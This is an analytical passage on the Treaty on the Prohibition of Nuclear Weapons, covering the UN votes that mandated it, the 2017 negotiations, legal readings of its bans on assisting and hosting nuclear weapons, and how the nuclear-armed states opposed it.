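### A mandate by majority vote

The choice of forum determined whether the nuclear powers could block the treaty. The NPT review conferences and the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva, both work by consensus, so any nuclear power that belongs to them can block a result. In the General Assembly, each UN member has one vote and no state has a veto. The Assembly cannot impose disarmament, but it can call a conference to write a treaty, and the resulting treaty has the status of a UN-negotiated agreement.

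Supporters moved gradually toward a mandate to negotiate. The Assembly set up a working group open to all states, which met in 2013. The five recognized nuclear powers boycotted it, and Müller and Wunderlich believe this helped those who wanted to proceed without them. In 2015 Austria, supported by Mexico, South Africa and Ireland, won a resolution for a second working group. No NATO member voted for it.

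More than 100 states took part in the second group, which met in Geneva in 2016, according to ICAN's *un resolution to ban nuclear weapons in 2017*. Considine describes the main alternatives to a simple ban as a full convention, a framework of several linked agreements, and an immediate ban with protocols on verification to follow. A group of 21 states, including allies of nuclear powers, preferred a "progressive approach" of smaller measures within the existing forums. Norway sought a consensus, but the majority recommended a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban.

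Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa sponsored the resolution that followed (*Statement from Executive Director Daryl G. Kimball*). It went to the First Committee, where all UN members deal with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. These are the UN's figures for the main votes, including two on related resolutions.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
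| 27 October 2016 | First Committee: no one should ever use nuclear weapons again | 143 | 16 | 24 |
| 27 October 2016 | First Committee: the Humanitarian Pledge | 135 | 33 | 14 |
| 27 October 2016 | First Committee: negotiate a ban in 2017 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| 23 December 2016 | General Assembly: negotiate a ban in 2017 | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 July 2017 | Negotiating conference: adopt the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

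The United Nations' *First Committee Sends 22 Texts to General Assembly* records the three votes, all taken on the same October afternoon. Support fell as the demand became more concrete. Twenty fewer states voted to negotiate a ban than voted for the general statement about use, and more than twice as many voted against. More governments therefore accepted the humanitarian argument than the treaty, although a large majority accepted both.

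Sixteen fewer states voted in December than in October, so the smaller majority does not mean that supporters had changed their minds. According to the UN General Assembly's roll call for December, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea did not vote. *The UN votes to proceed with nuclear weapons ban negotiations* (Mecklin, 2016) reports that in October North Korea voted in favour and China abstained. The UN's summary of the October meeting, however, quotes China's delegate as saying that he voted no. China's abstention in December makes Mecklin's version more likely.

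The December roll call also lists three NATO members, Albania, Estonia and Italy, in favour of negotiations. None of them attended the talks, so these votes were probably mistakes and not signs of a split in the alliance.

The UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016) invited every UN member to the conference and welcomed contributions from civil society. It scheduled two short sessions in New York. Unless the conference agreed otherwise, the Assembly's rules of procedure would apply, so a two-thirds majority could adopt a treaty. In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledged that verifiably destroying the weapons would take further measures, so states knew from the start that they were negotiating only part of what disarmament requires.

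### Norway leaves and the Netherlands attends

Norway had helped start the initiative, but it voted against the mandate in December 2016 and stayed away from the talks. A conservative government had replaced Støre's centre-left coalition in 2013, and Norway's funding for ICAN ended that year. The new government abstained on the 2015 resolution and joined the 2016 working group, where it argued that any legal framework must come from a process that included the nuclear powers.

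*Three Models Away from The Bomb*, a thesis that draws on ministry records and six interviews with officials, finds that the limits of Norway's own disarmament norm explain the country's shift better than the change of government or a rising external threat. This suggests that Norwegian support for disarmament may never have extended to a treaty that its allies rejected. By the time of the shift, the initiative no longer depended on Norway, since Austria and Mexico had hosted conferences of their own and other states were ready to sponsor resolutions.

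The Netherlands was the only NATO member to join the talks, which it did because of the pressure that followed the PAX petition. Its government had warned that it could not sign a treaty that conflicted with its NATO commitments, lacked adequate verification or undermined the NPT. It concluded that the final text failed on all three counts. The Dutch delegation had proposed a "temporality clause" to address the conflict with NATO, but many other delegations opposed it.

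### The negotiations of 2017

The Costa Rican diplomat Elayne Whyte Gómez presided over the talks, which ran from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July. The states disagreed about how strict the treaty should be. Some wanted to forbid the transit of nuclear weapons through their territory, raise the standard of inspections, set penalties for cheating, require NPT membership or remove the right to withdraw. According to Müller and Wunderlich, the negotiators settled for the weaker options because they had set themselves a tight deadline and some states resisted anything stronger.

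Sweden and Switzerland, both early supporters of the initiative, were disappointed. Sweden had wanted the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access, as the verification standard. Müller and Wunderlich think the negotiators could at least have required all parties to negotiate stronger checks once a world without nuclear weapons came near. That would have taken little time and answered part of the criticism.

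On the last day, the Netherlands objected to the text and asked for a recorded vote. Singapore abstained, complaining that the conference had left out its proposals on how the treaty related to other agreements. The remaining 122 participants voted in favour, far more than the two-thirds required. Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor, told the delegates that nuclear weapons "have always been immoral" and were now "also illegal".

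Some of the 122 states that voted for the treaty made clear that they had not promised to join it. The United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty* reports that the Marshall Islands said it would weigh the treaty against its alliance with the United States, and that Iran said its legal obligations and positions had not changed. Sweden voted yes with a long list of reservations and has since joined NATO. The 122 votes show how many governments wanted such a treaty to exist, which was easier than agreeing to be bound by it. Supporters also differed on whom the treaty condemned. Malaysia's delegate said it stigmatized the weapons and not the states that have them.

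### The humanitarian playbook

Written in general terms, the method has eight steps:

1. Describe the weapon by the harm it does to people, so that states without it have as much right to speak as its owners.
2. Persuade the owners to accept a mild statement about that harm, and cite it afterwards.
3. Hold conferences outside the usual forums, where scientists, relief workers and survivors can present evidence without anyone having to negotiate a text.
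4. Identify a gap in the law and publish a pledge to fill it, which governments can join one at a time.
5. Fund a single coalition of campaign groups and divide the work between it, sympathetic diplomats and a trusted neutral body.
6. Take the issue to a forum that decides by majority, starting with a working group and then seeking a mandate to negotiate.
7. Draft a short prohibition that needs neither the owners' expertise nor their consent, and leave verification for later.
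8. Set an early deadline and adopt the treaty by vote if consensus fails.

Participants and scholars disagree about how far anyone planned this. Some critics say the humanitarian initiative was not about a ban until radicals hijacked it to shame the Western nuclear powers. Egeland (2019) rejects this account in *Oslo's "new Track"*, using interviews and internal documents from Norway's foreign ministry. He finds that a new legal instrument outlawing the weapons was a key aim of the Norwegian government from 2010, and Støre's speech that February supports this finding.

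Events shaped the treaty's form more than planning did. ICAN campaigned for a full convention for about its first five years, and most governments accepted a simple ban only after the 2015 review conference failed. Norway, which had the clearest early plan, ended up opposing the treaty. Other states adapted the plan each time the nuclear powers refused to take part, until they had a treaty they could finish without them.

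## The treaty text: bans on assisting and hosting as leverage

The nuclear-armed states stayed out of the TPNW, but they run their arsenals with help from other countries. They aim test missiles at ranges abroad, keep bombs at allied air bases and rely on foreign companies for missile work. Two clauses of the treaty forbid its parties to provide this kind of help, so each new party could in principle make an arsenal harder to maintain.

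### The seven prohibitions

In Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to do seven things. In plain words, a party may not:

- (a) develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- (b) hand the weapons, or control over them, to anyone;
- (c) receive the weapons, or control over them, from anyone;
- (d) use them or threaten to use them;
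- (e) "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits;
- (f) seek or receive help from anyone in doing it;
- (g) allow anyone to station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on its territory, or anywhere else under its control.

For non-nuclear states already bound by the NPT, the assistance clause (e) and the stationing clause (g) are the largest additions. The NPT's ban on assistance applies only to the five recognized nuclear powers, and the NPT does not formally stop a non-nuclear state from hosting an ally's bombs if the ally keeps control of them. Paragraph (f) also covers requests that fail. If Poland had been a party to the ban treaty, it would have broken it in 2025 by asking for American nuclear weapons, even though it did not get them.

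Earlier disarmament treaties have similar bans on assistance, as Casey-Maslen (2018) explains in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned help to states and international organizations, and the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention extended the ban to companies and individuals. In 2008, the negotiators of the cluster munitions ban left out the words "in any way" because some NATO members wanted to be able to plan operations with the United States. The negotiators also added an article that expressly allows military cooperation with states outside the ban. The TPNW restores "in any way" and has no such article.

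### What counts as assistance

During the 2017 talks, the Netherlands asked for definitions of "assist", "encourage" and "induce", and Singapore complained that the provision was "not clear". The final text defines none of them. The most detailed reading comes from Norwegian People's Aid, which counts help as assistance when it meets these conditions:

- The help contributes significantly to a prohibited activity, even if the activity could have gone ahead without it.
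- The activity is under way or close at hand, and not just a theoretical possibility.
- The state knows that its conduct will, in the ordinary course of events, help.

Encouragement means trying to persuade someone to do, or keep doing, something the treaty prohibits. The attempt does not have to succeed, and a government that has endorsed nuclear weapons in a policy document continues to encourage them until it clearly withdraws the endorsement. Inducement means offering something in return for the prohibited act. The recipient of assistance, encouragement or inducement can be a state outside the treaty, so a party may not help France maintain its arsenal even though the TPNW does not bind France.

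These are supporters' interpretations. Casey-Maslen worked for ICAN when he wrote his article and now edits the monitor that Norwegian People's Aid publishes, so the monitor does not independently confirm the article. The treaty names no court to settle such questions, and the interpretations matter only as far as governments accept them.

Norwegian People's Aid has applied its test to the 33 umbrella states. The table shows what these states would have to stop doing if they joined the treaty.

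| Conduct in 2025 | Umbrella states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing nuclear doctrines | 33 | NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept |
| Taking part in nuclear planning | 33 | NATO's Nuclear Planning Group |
| Providing military capabilities | 15 | Aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs |
| Joining nuclear strike exercises | 13 | NATO's yearly Steadfast Noon |
| Giving logistical or technical support | 6 | Guarding bases where an ally keeps its weapons |
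| Letting companies make or maintain key parts | 5 | Work on French missiles |
| Owning or financing producers | 4 | Italy's stake in the arms company Leonardo |

Seventeen of the 33, including Australia, Canada and Japan, appear only under doctrine and planning. They help through declarations and meetings, which they could end without moving any weapons. Ending them would still be a serious break with Washington, because these declarations put them under the US nuclear umbrella.

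### Where lawyers and governments disagree

The treaty's ban on hosting covers stationing, installation and deployment but does not mention transit, so a ship carrying nuclear weapons seems to be allowed into a party's waters if it soon leaves. Norwegian People's Aid suggests that a stay would normally have to last at least 72 hours to count as deployment, though a shorter one could count at a time of high tension. The treaty itself sets no time limit, so a government could defend a different number.

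Secrecy makes this rule hard to apply. The United States neither confirms nor denies that a given ship carries nuclear weapons. In 2016 it warned its NATO allies in a leaked discussion document that a ban would make this policy impossible, according to Hall's *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence* (2016). Bombers raise a similar problem because many can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. When Norwegian fighters escorted an American B-52 over Oslo in March 2025, Norwegian People's Aid could not tell whether the flight was a nuclear or conventional demonstration, so it recorded no conflict with the treaty.

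Some national laws are clearer on transit than the treaty. Austria's constitutional act of 1999 bans transporting nuclear weapons in the country, and Mongolia has a similar law. Ireland's *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019* makes it a crime to transfer a nuclear weapon and defines "transfer" to include its physical "movement". On its face, this covers carrying one through Irish territory. The Irish act would be hard to enforce against a visiting navy, since warships are normally immune from other countries' courts.

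Joint exercises with no nuclear component are easier to judge. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Nuclear Umbrella Arrangements and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) argues that a party may operate alongside a nuclear-armed state as long as its own task has no "nexus", or direct connection, with a prohibited act. The clinic relies on the landmine ban, which has an identical assistance clause. NATO members that had joined that ban kept fighting beside the United States, then the only NATO member outside it.

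The precedent is helpful but not exact. Soldiers can run an operation without anyone laying a mine, but NATO describes its defence as a mix of conventional and nuclear forces. In October 2025, about 70 aircraft from 14 members took part in Steadfast Noon, which rehearses a nuclear strike. Some of these countries have no aircraft that carry nuclear bombs and probably practised support such as escort or refuelling. Norwegian People's Aid counts joining such an exercise as encouragement. It is less certain about conventional support in general, which it would judge by how much the support contributes.

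Lawyers also disagree about whether an umbrella state itself threatens to use nuclear weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic thinks it arguably does, because it publicly accepts an ally's promise to use them on its behalf. Norwegian People's Aid says that support for deterrence encourages possession but does not, by itself, encourage use.

Two readings of the treaty would both require an ally to give up its nuclear umbrella, but they differ on whether it must do so before joining, which affects how hard joining would be. According to *Is the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Accessible to Umbrella States?*, a state that places itself under a nuclear umbrella cannot join without breaching a core provision. Norwegian People's Aid believes that ratifying could be enough to cancel a state's earlier endorsements of nuclear weapons, provided the state then distances itself from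 any further ones. It could do this by adding a footnote to an alliance document saying that it does not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons on its behalf.

Intelligence sharing is an issue for at least one party to the treaty, New Zealand, which belongs to the Five Eyes network with Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Casey-Maslen writes that it would be unlawful for a party to gather and share intelligence for choosing nuclear targets, though work against the spread of nuclear weapons is lawful. A small partner may never learn how its information was used, in which case it probably would not breach the treaty, because assistance is unlawful only if the party knows what it is assisting. A station on a party's soil that relayed orders to nuclear-armed submarines would be harder to excuse, because the party would know its purpose from the start.

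Whether supplying uranium breaches the treaty also depends on what the supplier knows. Casey-Maslen considers it an obvious breach to supply nuclear material to someone the supplier knows will put it in a weapon. But the treaty's preamble protects peaceful nuclear energy, so a party can presumably sell reactor fuel to a nuclear-armed state. Such sales may free the buyer's own uranium for military use, but the link is probably too remote to count as assistance. The issue matters most to Kazakhstan, which supplies 43 per cent of the world's mined uranium, according to NTI's *Kazakhstan*.

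The least settled question is whether the treaty bans financing. The treaty does not mention finance, but Cuba declared when it joined that financing a prohibited activity is also prohibited. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* adds that the cluster munitions ban does not mention finance either, but many people read its assistance clause as covering finance.

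Norwegian People's Aid takes a middle position. A bank may buy ordinary shares in a company that makes nuclear weapons, but it may not hold a significant or controlling stake or make a loan earmarked for the weapons. No fixed percentage defines "significant". Norwegian People's Aid objects to Italy's 30.2 per cent stake in Leonardo and Spain's 4.08 per cent stake in Airbus, among other holdings. Leonardo and Airbus each own part of a company that builds French nuclear missiles. If 4 per cent is significant, the rule would cover many large investors, and a government that wanted to protect its banks could reasonably argue for a higher threshold.

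### From treaty duties to criminal law

Article 5 requires each party to prevent and punish prohibited activity by anyone under its jurisdiction, including private companies. Only Ireland and Niue have passed laws specifically for this purpose. The Irish act covers assisting, encouraging and inducing, and its maximum penalty is life imprisonment, compared with ten years in Niue.

In at least 20 other parties, the treaty became domestic law automatically on ratification, but prosecutors may still have no offence to charge. Some countries rely on older laws. Austria's criminal code punishes anyone who helps with a nuclear weapons offence, and New Zealand's 1987 act forbids "aiding, abetting or procuring" one. Other parties' laws cover only terrorists or people without a licence, so they would not stop a company from doing authorized work for a foreign arsenal.

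The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the wider Red Cross movement has called for a ban on nuclear weapons since 1948. The ICRC has also published a model law that countries with a British-style legal system can adapt.

### A NATO host state considers joining

Suppose that a Dutch government decided to join. The Netherlands has an estimated 10 to 15 American nuclear bombs at Volkel air base, and Dutch pilots would drop them if the United States authorized it. The government would have to take these steps:

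1. Sign the treaty. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed but not ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose. The American non-paper warned that a ban could therefore have effects before it entered into force, according to a reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016).
2. Ratify it. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for the Netherlands, the government must declare to the UN Secretary-General whether any foreign nuclear weapons are on its territory.
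3. Get the bombs removed. Article 4 lets a host join while the weapons are still there, but it must ensure their removal by a deadline, which the parties set at 90 days in 2022.
4. End the air force's nuclear role. Dutch crews would stop training for nuclear missions, and Dutch forces would stop guarding and servicing the bombs. The country could no longer host or join Steadfast Noon.
5. Stop taking part in nuclear planning, and reject any new NATO statement that endorses nuclear weapons.
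6. Stop Airbus, which has its headquarters in the Netherlands, from taking part in work on French nuclear missiles through its subsidiaries and joint ventures.

Ninety days is very little time compared with the ten years a nuclear-armed party may take to destroy its arsenal. The bombs also remain in American custody, so the Dutch could demand their removal but not carry it out. A careful government would agree on a schedule with Washington before ratifying. The Airbus problem might be harder still, because it also involves France and Germany, and a company much larger than its missile business.

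The Netherlands could stay in NATO. The alliance's founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and the Harvard clinic argues that a member could leave the nuclear umbrella without breaking any legal obligation to its allies. The Dutch could still defend other members and take part in conventional operations. They could keep their F-35 fighters for conventional use and receive American aircraft on visits with no nuclear purpose. Several allies already set their own limits on nuclear weapons when the clinic wrote in 2018. Denmark, Norway and Spain did not allow them on their territory in peacetime, and Iceland and Lithuania did not allow them even in war.

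American officials took the possibility seriously. ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016) quotes the non-paper as saying that efforts to ban the weapons or delegitimize deterrence "are fundamentally at odds with NATO's basic policies on deterrence". A country that joined might have to repudiate American promises to defend it with nuclear weapons. It might also feel obliged to block all nuclear cooperation within NATO. According to Hall, the document warned that this could "splinter Alliance consensus".

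Casey-Maslen accepts that a party would have to repudiate those promises, but he calls the claim about blocking "clearly wrong", because a party must follow the rules itself but has no duty to impose them on its allies. His legal point is persuasive, but part of the political problem remains. An alliance that decides by consensus will have trouble presenting a united threat to an enemy when one member has publicly rejected that threat.

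A year later, Christopher Ford, then a White House official, explained the government's objections in a speech, *Responding to the "Ban"* (Ford, 2017). He said the treaty would not eliminate a single weapon but might make war more likely by undermining "extended deterrence" (the nuclear umbrella). He also feared that some people would interpret the assistance clause as forbidding any security relationship with a country that relies on nuclear weapons. Harvard and Norwegian People's Aid both reject this interpretation, so his fear was about how far activists might push the clause. A wavering ally could settle the matter by stating its own interpretation when it joined.

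Ford's complaint about withdrawal is stronger. A party must give 12 months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it must stay in the treaty until the conflict ends. A country that gave up the American nuclear umbrella and was then invaded could not lawfully return to it during the war. Supporters can reply that a ban that parties could leave in wartime would fail when it mattered most. A Dutch or Polish defence minister would probably see the restriction as a reason not to join.

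If one country stopped hosting nuclear weapons, the number in Europe would not necessarily fall. In 2021, when German politicians were debating whether to stop hosting, NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that countries in eastern Europe could host the weapons instead.

### Kazakhstan's missile range

Kazakhstan is one of the treaty's leading supporters, but it is also a military ally of Russia and leases it the Sary-Shagan missile range. When Kazakhstan ratified the TPNW in 2019, critics said that it relied on Russia's nuclear deterrent and that it broke the treaty by letting Russia test missile defences at the range, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2019).

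Neither charge was conclusive. The alliance has never adopted an official document that gives it a nuclear role, although Russia's defence minister said in 2024 that Russian doctrine allows for a nuclear umbrella over the alliance's members. In the treaty that makes Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, Kazakhstan also promised not to assist or encourage anyone's nuclear weapons programme. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor considers any conventional testing at the range compatible with the TPNW.

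On 11 April 2023, Russia launched an intercontinental missile from Astrakhan, and its training warhead hit a mock target at Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Is Kazakhstan assisting Russia's nuclear-weapons programme?* set out the case that Kazakhstan assists the development of nuclear weapons by allowing such tests on its territory. Article 1 of the treaty prohibits developing nuclear weapons, and testing the missiles built to carry them is part of developing them. Arms Control Association's *An Early Test for the TPNW* reported a Russian defence ministry statement that supports this reading, which said the launch would help the "development of new strategic missile systems".

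Kazakhstan's best defence would be that a missile is not a nuclear weapon. The treaty defines neither term, and Ireland's law excludes delivery systems that can be separated from the weapon. But that defence would show only that the missile itself is not prohibited. Casey-Maslen argues that supplying missile technology is unlawful when the supplier knows the missiles will carry nuclear warheads, and lending a range for such missiles seems to help at least as directly.

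The monitor urged Kazakhstan to say whether it had approved the launch, objected to it or not known about it. Russia used the range for another such test in April 2024, and the monitor then judged that Kazakhstan had broken the treaty. Kazakhstan was the only party it faulted that year. The monitor found no such test in 2025 and rated Kazakhstan compliant again. Kazakhstan co-sponsored the 2024 UN resolution urging other states to join the treaty. The breach evidently did not stop the parties from reconfirming Kazakhstan in March 2025 as co-chair of their working group on helping victims of nuclear weapons.

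The treaty's other parties had reasons to be lenient with Kazakhstan, which has suffered badly from nuclear testing and would find it hard to evict Russia. Russia is building its own test base in Siberia, which could replace Sary-Shagan. If the new base does replace it, Kazakhstan will have stopped assisting Russia without Russia giving up anything.

The Marshall Islands has a similar problem but has not joined. Its parliament was considering ratification in June 2018, according to *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Compact*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The country leases land at Kwajalein Atoll to the United States for a missile test site. The United States launched unarmed intercontinental missiles towards the site in February, May and November 2025. If the Marshall Islands joined, it would have to end such tests.

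### Few parties have anything to withhold

The treaty does not bind outsiders, so the United States can ask Germany to store American nuclear bombs, and Germany can agree, without either breaking it. The treaty provides no penalties even for parties that violate it. Under Article 11, parties that disagree about what the treaty requires must consult each other, and a meeting of the parties can offer to mediate or recommend a deadline for whatever procedure they choose. The meeting cannot fine a government, suspend its membership or order an inspection of a missile range.

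The clauses could still have a large effect if states that now assist the nuclear powers joined. In 2025, Norwegian People's Aid found that 38 states, none of them parties, assisted or encouraged nuclear weapons activities. They included all the umbrella states, four nuclear powers that help each other or their allies, and the Marshall Islands. It found no violation by any of the 99 parties and signatories. Most of these had no foreign nuclear weapons to remove or missile factories to close, so they could comply easily and the nuclear powers lost little. The nuclear powers could lose more support if Belgium or the Marshall Islands joined than if a dozen states with no role in any country's nuclear forces did.

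## Statements, votes and pressure: how the nuclear powers resisted

The countries that could weaken a nuclear arsenal by joining the TPNW are mostly allies of the state that owns it, and the United States has worked to keep its allies out. All nine nuclear-armed states now oppose the treaty in public, though some began much earlier and argued much harder than others. Their statements, votes and letters are the most direct evidence of how the stigma campaign affected them. They have used four of the five responses that Sauer and Reveraert list: avoidance, rejection, pride and blaming others. None has accepted the treaty's judgement and begun to disarm.

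### Staying away and keeping quiet

France, Russia, Israel and North Korea skipped all three humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014. The United States and Britain went only to the last, in Vienna, where China took part informally. India and Pakistan attended all three. None of the nine nuclear powers joined the treaty talks in 2017. Sauer and Reveraert classify these absences as avoidance.

The nuclear powers boycotted the 2017 negotiations because they could not have blocked a treaty there, and their presence would have made the result look more legitimate. It is harder to explain why the United States and Britain attended the 2014 Vienna conference, since they had missed the two previous meetings without any penalty. They may have hoped to slow the movement towards a ban, or they may have found another absence hard to explain to allies and voters.

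Campaigners tried to make the boycott itself embarrassing. *Majority of states agree to ban nuclear weapons at United Nations* (2017), by the British disarmament group Article 36, contrasted the boycott with the UK government's claim to support multilateral disarmament and a world without nuclear weapons. This charge of hypocrisy partly gets around Goffman's condition that the target must share the standard, because the government had already publicly claimed to hold it.

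Like Israel, host states often avoid the issue through secrecy. The European hosts will not say whether American bombs are on their territory, although the answer is widely known. Sauer and Reveraert add the example of Japan, whose government long hid its agreements with Washington. These let American warships carry nuclear weapons into Japanese ports and would have let the United States bring such weapons back during a war in Korea. Because of Hiroshima, Japanese officials had an obvious reason to hide this from voters.

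These habits are decades older than the ban campaign, and hosts also have military reasons for secrecy. The habits suggest that some governments already found nuclear weapons awkward to defend at home, but they are not evidence that the treaty made the weapons more awkward to defend.

### Rejecting the treaty and any rule it might create

Within hours of the treaty's adoption on 7 July 2017, the United States, Britain and France announced that they "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it", as quoted in ASIL's *United Nations Conference Adopts Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). They added that their legal obligations would not change. On 20 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, NATO issued a statement arguing that the ban would neither reduce arsenals nor make any country safer, because it "will not engage any state actually possessing nuclear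 weapons".

In October 2018 Russia and China joined the three Western powers in a statement opposing the treaty. The five said they would not support, sign or ratify it, that it risked undermining the NPT, and that they preferred gradual disarmament. They also denied that it set any new standard or norm.

Much of this language has a legal purpose. Customary international law consists of rules that bind states without a treaty, because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. If enough governments came to treat nuclear weapons as illegal for everyone, a court might one day decide that the ban bound states that had never signed. A state can try to protect itself under the "persistent objector" doctrine, which exempts states that object openly and consistently while a customary rule is forming.

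The Western powers, NATO and then the five all said they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law. This goes further than persistent objection, which exempts only the objector, because it denies that a rule is forming for anyone. Existing law gives them good support. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that no customary rule specifically prohibited the use of nuclear weapons, partly because a number of states still adhered to deterrence. A customary ban on possession would be even harder to show while 42 states rely on the weapons.

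This legal strategy makes the statements poor evidence of stigma. A persistent objector has to keep objecting, especially when the rule seems to be gaining support. The powers issued statements when states adopted the treaty, when it opened for signature, shortly before the first UN vote urging states to join, and when it was about to enter into force. A careful government lawyer would have advised making these statements even if no minister felt any discomfort.

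Sauer and Reveraert call the July 2017 statement the most forceful evidence of stigma rejection. But rejection in their sense requires a state to admit that the stigma exists, and a state can refuse to join a treaty without admitting that. The argument based on the NPT fits this definition best. In it, the five treat North Korea's arsenal as a disgrace and their own as lawful, so they accept that nuclear weapons can discredit an owner and disagree only about which owners that applies to.

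### Keeping the peace and blaming rivals

The three Western powers also engaged in counter-stigmatization by praising nuclear deterrence. According to JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017), they credited it with more than 70 years of peace in Europe and North Asia and called it "essential".

The historical claim is too broad. The Korean War began in 1950, within those 70 years, and killed millions of people in North Asia even though the United States had nuclear weapons. Defenders of deterrence have a stronger case when they say that the nuclear powers have avoided a full-scale war with each other. Even that may be partly due to alliances, trade or luck, and there is no way to test what would have happened in the Cold War without nuclear weapons.

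Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave each side new arguments. Gibbons and Herzog describe in *Nuclear Disarmament and Russia's War on Ukraine* how Moscow used its arsenal as a "shield" to deter others from intervening in a conventional war. Campaigners can therefore say that deterrence protects aggressors. Governments near Russia mostly concluded that they needed deterrence themselves, and Finland and Sweden sought the protection of NATO, a nuclear alliance.

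In other official arguments, the nuclear powers blame a rival. In 2017 the three Western powers complained that the treaty ignored threats such as North Korea, according to the South China Morning Post's *122 countries adopt global treaty banning nuclear weapons*. North Korea blames American hostility. India blames Pakistan, which cites India's stronger conventional forces. The Pakistani leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto once said that his people would eat grass if necessary to get a bomb.

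These explanations are circular, but they are hard to answer because some of the threats are real. Governments that give them also concede more than those that argue that nuclear weapons keep the peace. A government that says it keeps the bomb only because of a dangerous neighbour implies that it would otherwise be better off without one, and campaigners can hold it to that. Still, a government that felt no stigma would probably explain its arsenal the same way, since most states justify their weapons by pointing to their enemies.

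### Letters and leaked papers

The Obama administration began pressing against a ban treaty before the UN had agreed to negotiate one, although Obama had often spoken of his hope for a world without nuclear weapons. In 2016 a State Department spokesperson warned that a "polarizing and unverifiable ban treaty" could harm more practical disarmament efforts, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 33*. By September, the United States and other nuclear-armed countries were trying to stop the resolution that would authorize talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Weighs Nuclear Weapons Ban Talks* (2016).

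The most important document is the leaked paper that Washington sent to its NATO allies that October. InDepthNews gave its title as "Defense Impacts of Potential United Nations General Assembly Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty". Sputnik (2016), a Russian state outlet relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo, dated it 17 October and quoted its main request. Washington asked allies and partners to vote against negotiations, "not to merely abstain", and to stay out of any talks that followed.

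Ten days later, every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no. The paper probably had less effect than ICAN suggested when it said the allies had heeded the American call. No NATO member had backed even the 2015 working group, so many needed little persuading. Norway did move from abstention to opposition, but its government was already turning against a ban. The request itself is the best evidence that Washington was worried, since it had no reason to warn allies against abstaining unless it thought some might.

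*NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), by the Dutch campaign group PAX, replied to the military arguments published the same month. It accepted that a treaty might rule out operations involving nuclear weapons, but not general defence. PAX and the US government therefore agreed that an ally that joined the treaty might have to give up its nuclear role, but disagreed about how much of the alliance would suffer.

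Sweden was not yet in NATO when it voted for the treaty in July 2017, but it trained with American forces and would depend on their help in a crisis. That summer the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart in a letter that signing could damage military cooperation. The government ordered an inquiry, which advised against joining. In 2019 the government announced that it would not sign for the time being. The American warning probably influenced the decision, as did Sweden's fear of Russia and its doubts about the text.

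In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the US government wrote to countries that had already ratified it. In the letter, obtained by the Associated Press, it said that the five original nuclear powers and its NATO allies "stand unified" against the treaty's possible consequences (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*, 2020). It recognized each country's sovereign right to join but said the recipients had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw (Washington Examiner, *US calls for UN members to ditch nuclear weapons ban*).

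None of the countries withdrew, and the fiftieth ratification arrived within days. Campaigners could fairly ask why a great power was lobbying small countries to leave a treaty that it considered useless. Washington's answer was that a treaty can fail to remove a single warhead and still weaken the NPT. That is consistent, but the letter contained no visible reward for withdrawing or penalty for staying, and a government that had publicly championed the ban would have lost face by changing its mind.

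### How the nine powers differed

The nuclear-armed states were most divided in October 2016, when the First Committee voted on whether to negotiate. The table shows their votes and their attendance at the humanitarian conferences.

| State | Conferences attended, 2013–2014 | Vote to negotiate, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Vienna | Against |
| United Kingdom | Vienna | Against |
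| France | None | Against |
| Russia | None | Against |
| Israel | None | Against |
| China | Vienna, informally | Abstained |
| India | All three | Abstained |
| Pakistan | All three | Abstained |
| North Korea | None | In favour |

The three Western nuclear powers had the most reason to worry about a ban. Campaigners could reach their voters, and all three belong to an alliance in which most members have no nuclear weapons. The United States also relies on other countries' bases for the nuclear bombs it keeps in Europe. China, India and Pakistan had no allies under a nuclear umbrella whom a ban might draw away, so they lost nothing by abstaining. For China and India, abstaining could also show sympathy with the non-nuclear majority, whose goodwill they want. China has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and India has long called for disarmament that applies equally to everyone.

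North Korea voted to negotiate a ban seven weeks after it tested a nuclear device on 9 September 2016. It was evidently trying to embarrass the United States and had no plan to disarm.

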